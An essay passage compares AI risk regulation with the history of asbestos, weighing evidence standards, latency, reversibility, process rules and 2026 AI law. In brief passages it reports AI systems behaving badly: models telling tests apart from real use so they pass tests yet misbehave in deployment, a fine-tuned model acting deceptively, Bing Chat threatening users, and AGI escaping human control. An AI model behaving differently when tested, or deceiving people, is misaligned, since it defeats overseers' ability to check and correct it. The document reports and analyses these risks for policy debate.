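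Elicitation's 2026 essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* mentions Zittrain's comparison but prefers to compare AI to PFAS, a group of long-lasting synthetic chemicals found in raincoats, food packaging and drinking water. Around 1961, toxicologists at the chemical company DuPont linked low doses to liver enlargement in rats, and the company suppressed the evidence. The essay mainly distinguishes acute harms from harms that accumulate. It is easy to observe a hiring program rejecting a candidate, but a program that always ranks certain candidates a little lower can do as much damage unnoticed. The essay argues that regulators should measure such cumulative harms and separate the scientific question of how large a risk is from the political question of whether to accept it.

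*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) lists asbestos among things "initially thought safe", along with lead, radium, tobacco and thalidomide, and recommends expert testing and slow releases of AI systems. Asbestos fits this list awkwardly, because Deane's report warned of harm within 20 years of the opening of the Canadian mines, and for most of the industry's history people had warnings and did not follow them up.

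Few writers on AI seem to cite the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) cites it for the precautionary principle but does not mention asbestos. Others make similar arguments without citing the report or mentioning asbestos. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) draws on European court rulings that allow restrictions when studies of a risk are inconclusive. *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance* (Amodio) contrasts environmental law, which formally adopted precaution, with digital regulation, which mostly lags behind innovation.

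Put together, these comparisons suggest an argument in five steps:

1. Credible early warnings about AI exist.
2. Conclusive evidence of harm will come only after wide exposure.
3. By then the harm will be hard to reverse.
4. Waiting is therefore likely to cost more than acting early.
5. So lack of proof does not justify postponing protective rules.

The first three steps are factual claims about AI, and each may be true of some harms and false of others.

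### Are there credible early warnings?

Deane reported injuries that doctors had already seen, whereas warnings of an AI catastrophe are partly predictions about systems nobody has built yet, so a sceptic can reasonably give them less weight.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes the historians Oreskes and Conway, who point out that early research on global warming and the ozone hole predicted damage before anyone had detected it, and that the prediction led people to look for it. So a warning can deserve attention before anyone has been harmed. But the ozone prediction rested on chemistry that other laboratories could check, and there is no comparably strong theory of AI. Models' average error falls predictably as developers train larger models on more data, but Kolt and colleagues point out that particular abilities can still appear suddenly.

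This uncertainty weakens reassuring forecasts as well as alarming ones. The mathematician Terence Tao expected the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, to remain too hard for AI for at least several years. Kolt and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model then solved over 25% of them, compared with 2% for earlier models.

Other warnings describe things that have already happened. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* recounts how OpenAI researchers training a model to write helpful, uplifting text accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, the score that training is meant to raise. The model produced hateful and sexually explicit text overnight, and nobody stopped it. The Elicitation essay lists harms to the public, including discriminatory hiring tools and programs that fabricate intimate images of named people, and argues that there is already substantial evidence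 for many of these harms.

These cases resemble Deane's evidence more than they resemble a forecast. The OpenAI accident shows that a small training mistake can make a model do the opposite of what its developers wanted. It is much weaker evidence that a future system could permanently escape human control, just as Deane's report of lung injuries was not evidence about cancer. Each asbestos disease had to be proved separately, and evidence of biased hiring software or fabricated images likewise mainly supports warnings about those harms.

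### Does the evidence come only after wide exposure?

Evidence of harm comes sooner for many AI harms than it did for asbestos. Students fooled Google's software with just a picture of a cat. Before releasing a model, developers can also use "red-teaming", in which testers try to make it behave dangerously. Kolt and colleagues suggest that interim red-team results could justify changing a safety standard. Officials in the early years of asbestos had fewer ways to test a product before workers breathed it in, although the rat experiments of 1911 were one.

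Slow harms, such as loss of skill or emotional dependence on a chatbot, fit the asbestos pattern better. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who writes that AI harms, like harms to privacy and public health, may be latent. Some victims cannot detect the harm at all. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* gives the example of people who pay a higher price for the same service and never learn what others pay.

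Nobody knows how long these harms take to appear, and the delay may be short. Researchers reported in a *Lancet* journal that endoscopists who routinely used AI to help interpret colonoscopies lost some of their own skill, which they found without decades of follow-up. Emotional dependence might take longer to appear, particularly in people who begin using chatbots as children.

As with asbestos, exposure to AI has outpaced regulation. According to *Regulating AI* (2026), policy discussions in American states began only after AI was in widespread use, and the resulting reports hardly considered slowing or refusing its adoption.

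Even wide exposure may not settle whether a technology causes harm. *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025) begins with Molly Russell, who died by suicide at 14 in 2017. A London inquest attributed her death to "depression and the negative effects of online content", yet scientists still debate whether and how digital technologies harm people. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same lack of consensus. The 1924 inquest into Nellie Kershaw's death also left the general question open, but researchers could later compare asbestos workers with a population that mostly did not handle the material. When nearly everybody uses a technology, researchers struggle to find an unexposed group.

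Rapid change makes the problem worse. Matias says that technology products change daily or weekly and adapt to each user, so research can be out of date before it is complete (University of Cambridge). The size of this latency lacuna depends on how long a harm takes to appear relative to how often the product changes. Evidence of how the British dust rules of 1931 affected mesothelioma was due roughly when the government replaced them. If an AI harm takes three years to appear and a company replaces its model every six months, the first evidence will be about a model six generations old. Counted in versions, that gap is wider than the one for asbestos, even though the latency is shorter.

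Whether evidence about an old AI model applies to its successor depends on the cause of the harm. Doctors who let AI do their work lose skill through lack of practice, whichever model they use, so evidence from an old model still applies to a new one. A tendency to produce hateful text may depend on how a company trained one model, and evidence about it may not apply to the next release. Asbestos researchers had an easier task in this respect, since the fibres stayed the same and only the dose changed.

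Some of the delay is also avoidable. Orben and Matias describe a cycle in which companies underfund safety research and leave it to independent scientists, who lack money and access to data. Causal evidence then comes late or never, so governments cannot act on it, and companies have even less reason to pay for research.

Orben and Matias propose remedies that would produce evidence sooner. The public would report harms to registries, as people already report polluted waterways. Under "minimum viable evidence", researchers would begin testing safer designs before the evidence of harm was complete. Starting these tests would require less evidence if a company obstructed independent research and kept its own safety testing secret. So wide exposure without good evidence results partly from how governments and companies organise research.

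### How hard is the harm to reverse?

Asbestos is hard to undo because the fibres stay in buildings and past exposure goes on causing disease. AI systems vary a great deal in how easily anyone can withdraw them:

| What people would need to withdraw | Who could do it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Asbestos in buildings | Specialist contractors, one building at a time | Disease from past exposure |
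| A hosted model, which runs on computers its developer controls | The developer, for all users at once | Effects of the model's past work |
| Openly released weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Nobody, once others have copied them | Working copies |
| A system on which an institution depends | The institution, once it has staff or a substitute | Lost skills |

A hosted AI model is much easier to withdraw than asbestos, and its developer may not need to withdraw it. Zittrain uses "intellectual debt" to mean reliance on systems whose workings people do not understand. *Intellectual Debt in the Agent Era*, lecture notes from the machine-learning group ML@CL, partly accepts this concern but argues that people who understand a decision's purpose can readily correct the model behind it by monitoring and retraining. However, someone must first notice the fault, which is difficult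 when harm develops slowly.

Openly released weights are worse than asbestos in one respect, because a surveyor can find asbestos in a school but nobody can trace every copy of a file. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* makes the same point about leaks and hacks, since AI systems can be copied and pasted. Most users abandon old weights as better models appear, which limits the harm from ordinary use, but a criminal who wants one dangerous ability may have no reason to upgrade.

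Zittrain and Doctorow's case is strongest on institutional dependence. A developer can switch off a model in a moment, but a hospital that has dismissed most of its radiologists cannot rehire them as fast. The same *Overview* warns that AI could become so enmeshed in power grids or the internet that people would not accept the consequences of turning it off. Kolt and colleagues add that the danger grows with the number of connections between systems. A faulty AI controller at a wastewater plant could discharge untreated effluent, and if the same water infrastructure cooled the data centres that run AI systems, the failure could spread to them too. This dependence is hard to reverse but, unlike mesothelioma, seldom permanent, because people can rebuild skills and install backups.

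*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes a far stronger claim about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human ability across a wide range of tasks. It holds that nobody could recall, patch or contain an AGI with strategic abilities if it pursued goals its makers did not intend. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden likewise fear that humanity might get only one chance. If they are right, the harm would be more final than that of asbestos, which governments could at least stop using after discovering their mistake. But the claim concerns a hypothetical system, so it depends on the predictions that are hardest to check.

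This exposes a weakness in the five-step argument, which works only if its first three steps are true of the same harm. Researchers have documented bias in face-recognition programs, but testers can find it early and developers can withdraw or retrain the programs. A permanent loss of control would be irreversible by definition, but the warnings about it are largely forecasts. Loss of skill in institutions comes closest to satisfying all three steps. Some evidence of it already exists, its full extent may become clear only after AI is widely used, and recovery would take years. However, it is much less deadly than asbestos in most occupations, though perhaps not in medicine.

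### One mineral and a technology with many uses

Asbestos caused several diseases, but always because people breathed in the fibres, so officials who controlled the dust reduced all the diseases at once. AI has no single route to harm. A rule that stops a chatbot from encouraging dependence in a teenager will do little about a biased hiring program, and a ban on "AI" would also cover translation and tumour detection. The Elicitation essay concedes that its own analogy has a similar limit, because the number of chemicals to regulate is reasonably finite and the physics of radiation does not change, while AI models multiply and small alterations can change how safe they are. Restricting systems that produce text and images also raises questions of free expression that restricting industrial chemicals does not.

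Manufacturers put asbestos into a great many products, and companies likewise build many products on a single foundation model, a general AI model. Kolt and colleagues describe how a small defect in such a model can spread to all of those products. A company that buys an AI product may not know which model is inside it. Unlike an asbestos fibre, a model can be retrained, which is often an advantage, but alterations can also introduce faults. Kolt and colleagues cite research in which models that produced insecure code also tended to give malicious advice and act deceptively in unrelated settings.

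The other large difference is how quickly the product changes and how soon its harms might appear. Britain took 33 years to move from Deane's report to its first dust rules, and asbestos changed little while officials hesitated. If AI's harms appeared faster, regulators could discover in months the kind of mistake that took the Factory Department decades to discover, but they would also have less time to use what they learned. A two-year health survey would have been quick enough for asbestos, but an AI product that changes every week would go through about a hundred versions before the survey ended.

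## How much evidence should come before rules on AI

The last two steps of the argument from asbestos to AI are that waiting will probably be worse than acting early, and that lack of proof therefore does not justify postponing rules. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while evidence about its effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Governments that act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. Bengio and colleagues recommend no particular policy, and experts disagree about which error is worse.

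### The case for a high standard

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes involving the most advanced AI models. It would have required developers to assess the risks of these models and be able to shut them down completely. Newsom did not want to wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wrote that California's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had complained to him that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties.

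In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that if governments pursue "highly committal policy", the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They also wanted research on marginal risk, meaning the risk that AI adds to that from older technology such as search engines. In 2025 Bommasani and co-authors argued in the journal *Science* that policy should help to generate evidence as well as rely on it.

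In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) defines rigorous evidence as information from transparent, replicable and sound methods, which can include theory and simulation, and scientific consensus as general agreement among experts as such evidence accumulates. Lucy Deane's 1898 report on asbestos dust falls far short of this standard, but the health survey she called for would have committed the government to very little.

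The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone can estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they point out that an insurer can price car accidents from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no similar past events or precise model to work from, so their estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude.

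This is a serious problem for the decision rule set out earlier, under which a measure is worthwhile if the probability of harm exceeds the measure's cost divided by the loss it would avoid. But the disagreement does not affect every measure. Suppose forecasters' estimates run from 0.1% to 10%. A measure that costs less than 0.1% of the loss is worthwhile on every estimate, and one that costs more than 10% is not worthwhile on any. It matters which forecaster is right only for measures in between. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that the costs and losses are very uncertain too. Even so, people can often agree that one measure is much cheaper than another.

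Kapoor and Narayanan also object on grounds of liberty, arguing that a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They prefer resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. In their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they suggest that governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials, and pay experts to find weaknesses in the computer systems of hospitals and power grids. They argue that restricting the release of AI models would gain only a few months, because openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones. They admit that governments have done little to improve resilience, which requires many agencies to work together.

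Resilience is a good answer to attacks, since people usually notice an attack. It works less well against a harm that builds up unnoticed, unless someone is looking for it. Resilience is also closer to precaution than the two writers suggest, because the measures the European Environment Agency recommends for dangers that nobody has yet imagined, such as long-term monitoring, would make a society more resilient.

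Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that dangerously literal or unreliable systems would fail early tests, so organisations would never trust them with important decisions. This expectation is less reassuring than it was in 2025, because Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, so a model may pass its tests and still behave badly in use.

Bronwyn Howell, writing for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, argues that precautionary tools are poorly suited to generative AI. In AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), she models precaution on drug approval, which requires a company to test a product extensively before selling it. Such tools work when regulators know roughly what could go wrong. The effects of a general chatbot depend on how millions of people use it, so a regulator cannot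 list them in advance. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, concludes that some harm is inevitable as society learns, and prefers rules for specific uses. Elsewhere she warns that general rules can delay benefits and give the public a false sense of security.

Howell is right that a test before release cannot rule out an effect that nobody has thought of. But society learns from harm only if someone records it, and the early history of asbestos shows how long harm can go unrecorded. Her argument is therefore a much stronger objection to requiring approval in advance than to monitoring afterwards.

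### What a false positive would cost

If a government restricts a safe AI system, people lose its benefits or get them later. If a diagnostic tool would save 500 lives a year, delaying it by two years would result in 1,000 preventable deaths. Asbestos eventually had substitutes for most uses, but a patient who cannot use the AI tool may have no equally good alternative.

Some of the loss comes from rules that are too broad. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of classing all AI in insurance as "high-risk", whether it decides claims or only turns scanned forms into text. They also describe how the United States once restricted exports of encryption software for fear of helping criminals. Courts and later administrations removed most of those limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

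Rules can also concentrate power in large firms. A compliance bill of $2 million a year is 20% of revenue for a company that earns $10 million, but 0.02% for one that earns $10 billion. If only a few developers remain, a flaw in one model can affect many products, and fewer outside researchers can examine the models closely. Lindsey (2026), in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, draws a similar lesson from the American Meat Inspection Act of 1906. Large meatpackers came to support the law once taxpayers were going to fund the inspections, and some historians argue that it burdened their smaller competitors.

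Lindsey's main example of harmful regulation is Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, the best known of the "Red Flag Acts". It required any self-propelled road vehicle to have a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least sixty yards ahead with a red flag. The speed limit was four miles an hour on open roads and two in towns. Parliament was thinking of steam engines that weighed up to fourteen tons, but the same limits later applied to motor cars of about one ton and were not lifted until 1896. Many commentators have blamed the Acts for Britain losing its early lead in cars, although Lindsey explicitly does not try to prove this.

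Howell's *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* uses the same story and presents the flag as a response to the motor car, but the British law came about twenty years before the first petrol cars. The law is also a poor example of precaution, because steam engines had already killed people on the roads when Parliament debated it. The rules failed because the vehicles changed and Parliament did not revise them. Britain's 1931 asbestos dust rules had the opposite fault. They stayed in force for 38 years while evidence grew that they were too weak. A fixed review date would have helped in both cases.

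Lindsey also gives an example that supports the other side. The American food law of 1906 required the government to prove that an added ingredient could make food harmful to health, which made it hard to act quickly and left questionable products on sale. Lindsey concludes that AI developers should demonstrate safety before harm occurs, a stricter requirement than SB 1047's.

### Rules that produce evidence

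In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reply to the calls for a high standard of evidence. They value evidence but argue that the existing evidence is biased, because companies choose what to disclose and researchers study what is easy to measure. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers can count a model's openly hostile statements about a group of people more easily than they can find subtler prejudice in its choice of words.

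Money may bias the evidence too. Casper and colleagues note that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had industry affiliations that it did not disclose. The article later gained a general note that some authors had unlisted affiliations. Such ties are a reason to check an argument carefully, but they do not make it wrong.

Casper and colleagues base their main proposal on a distinction between two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with an AI system. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to register, document, test and report. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, since these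 produce the missing evidence.

Casper and colleagues list 15 measures. Developers would register their most advanced systems with the government, including those they do not plan to release. They would assess the risks themselves and also have an independent party assess them. After release, they would monitor how people use a system and report serious incidents promptly. Employees who reported violations would have legal protection. Courts could compare a developer's safety records with those of its competitors, which none of the seven jurisdictions the researchers surveyed in February 2025 allowed. Without such duties, a company has a reason to avoid writing down dangers, because an opponent may use the document in court.

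Asbestos supports this proposal better than tobacco and fossil fuels, the historical cases that Casper and colleagues mainly use. Companies in those industries knew of serious risks and publicly cast doubt on them. With asbestos, the early failure was that hardly anyone looked for the risks. A process rule requiring factories to record what became of their workers, including those who left, could have supplied the mortality statistics that Deane lacked, and so provided strong evidence well before 1930.

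Casper and colleagues respond to the objection that the measures would burden developers by arguing that documentation would burden them less than a ban or a limit on use, and that the largest developers have already promised to do much of it. This answer is weaker for small companies, which have made no such promises. Casper and colleagues also defend rules that apply only above a certain training cost or amount of computing, arguing that a badly drawn threshold would at worst create some unnecessary paperwork. But it could also leave out models that matter. According to Lindsey, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 used about 3% of the computing needed to reach SB 1047's threshold, yet did better on a test of general ability than leading models from a few months earlier.

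Some process rules also restrict developers more than their name suggests. If a company must wait for an outside assessment before releasing a model, a slow assessor can delay the release as much as a temporary ban would.

Other critics fear that reporting duties will lead to overreach. Casper and colleagues reply that any later restriction would come from people persuaded by the new evidence, and that a democratic society should not be protected from information. This reply assumes that governments respond to evidence in proportion to its strength. They may overreact to a few frightening reports, particularly if nobody knows how many people used the product without harm, or they may act far too late, as Britain did on mesothelioma.

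The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers as measures that help however AI develops. The 2024 article also called for a registry, testing and incident reporting, though Casper and colleagues complain that it gave regulators no definite role. The two sides still disagree mainly about how much evidence should come before substantive rules.

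### Prediction and history as evidence

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics to lead a study of how the state should govern AI. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) count prediction, simulation and historical comparison as evidence, alongside observed harms. They write that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without seeing one explode. That prediction is easier than most predictions about AI, because physicists had a tested theory of nuclear reactions.

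Bommasani, Singer and colleagues offer closer historical parallels. A 1968 study for the American Petroleum Institute described a 25% rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide by 2000 as realistic and said it could melt the ice caps. Oil companies later modeled global warming fairly accurately while telling the public that it was uncertain. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues also describe tobacco companies that found evidence of harm in their own research and paid for campaigns to undermine it. They conclude that governments should require companies to disclose what they know about risks and have independent experts verify it.

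They warn against assuming that AI companies have the same motives as tobacco or oil companies. Many AI companies have called for transparency and published safety frameworks, though it is not yet known whether they will keep to them. The warning is fair, but the case for independent verification does not depend on companies having bad motives. Turner Brothers' in-house investigations, for example, missed the lung cancers at its asbestos factory at least partly through ignorance of statistics.

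Some critics thought even this approach too alarmist. The Internet Governance Project's *A Review of the Draft Report of the California Working Group* (2025) objected that the severe harms in the draft resembled internet harms that people had debated for years. If so, AI would add little risk and existing law might suffice. The working group's final report cites more recent evidence that models can help novices with biological and chemical weapons.

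### A worked example: AI companions

AI companions are chatbots that people use as friends or romantic partners. They have tens of millions of users, and Bengio and colleagues report that a small share of users show increased loneliness and less contact with other people. The chatbots may have caused this, or people who were already becoming lonelier may use them more. The evidence justifies a proper investigation but doesn't establish the cause, as with Montague Murray's patient in 1899.

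A calculation with invented numbers shows how a government might compare its options over ten years. Suppose AI companions give users 4 units of benefit a year and, if the suspected harm is real, cause 10 units of damage a year. Requiring companies to monitor and report costs 2 units in total and lets the government find out reliably after two years whether companions are harmful. Without that requirement, finding out takes eight years. In both cases the government bans companions as soon as it learns that they are harmful. The table counts damage, lost benefits and the cost of monitoring.

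| Option | Total cost if harmless | Total cost if harmful | Average cost if harm is 30% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban now | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Monitor and report | 2 | 54 | 17.6 |
| Wait | 0 | 88 | 26.4 |

With these numbers, monitoring is the cheapest option when the probability of harm is between about 6% and 73%, so people who disagree widely about the risk could still agree to monitor. The case for a ban gets stronger as latency increases. If monitoring took five years to give an answer, an immediate ban would become the cheapest option at a probability of about 54% instead of 73%.

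The result depends on effective monitoring. A survey of current users would miss people who had stopped because the product harmed them. The 1930 asbestos survey had the same flaw. Researchers would need to follow everyone who signed up in a given period, as Selikoff did with the insulation workers, and compare them with similar people who did not use AI companions. Companies would have to give independent researchers access to their records. The government should decide beforehand which findings would lead to restrictions.

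Regulators could restrict AI companions without banning them. The equivalent of asbestos dust control might be a limit on features that encourage children to use a companion for hours. This would impose a much smaller burden than a ban, so weaker evidence would be enough to justify it.

### The law in late 2026

California adopted a narrower law, SB 53, a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Since January 2026, large developers of the most advanced models have had to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. These process rules are precautionary because they apply before anyone has shown that a model will cause a catastrophe, but they do not require the state to approve a model before release. Linford (2026) reports in *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* that California sued OpenAI in November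 2026 over 80 incidents in which the company allegedly lost control of its AI systems.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. It bans a few practices outright, such as certain forms of social scoring, and requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce serious risks. Providers of "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, must meet safety requirements before putting the systems on the market and monitor them afterwards. The 2026 amendments postponed most of these duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The duties are precautionary where they cover a system that nobody has shown to be harmful. For hiring software they are partly preventive, because researchers have already documented discrimination by such tools.

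The United States has no comparable federal law. President Trump and leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord in September 2026. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. These commitments are intended as precautions and cover company procedures, but breaking them is not in itself illegal.

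Federal officials have also intervened more directly. At the government's request, OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" so that officials could assess its abilities, according to *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict two models because of what they could do in cyberattacks. These limits on access were substantive, and they were precautionary because they came before any proof that wider release would do harm. The White House also has a framework for evaluating advanced models but has not published it, according to *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Outside researchers therefore cannot check whether its tests are any good.

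Anthropic has since asked Congress to consider a longer-term restriction. *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026) describes an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use significantly more capable models to help improve later ones. This would be a substantive, precautionary rule, but it is still only a proposal.
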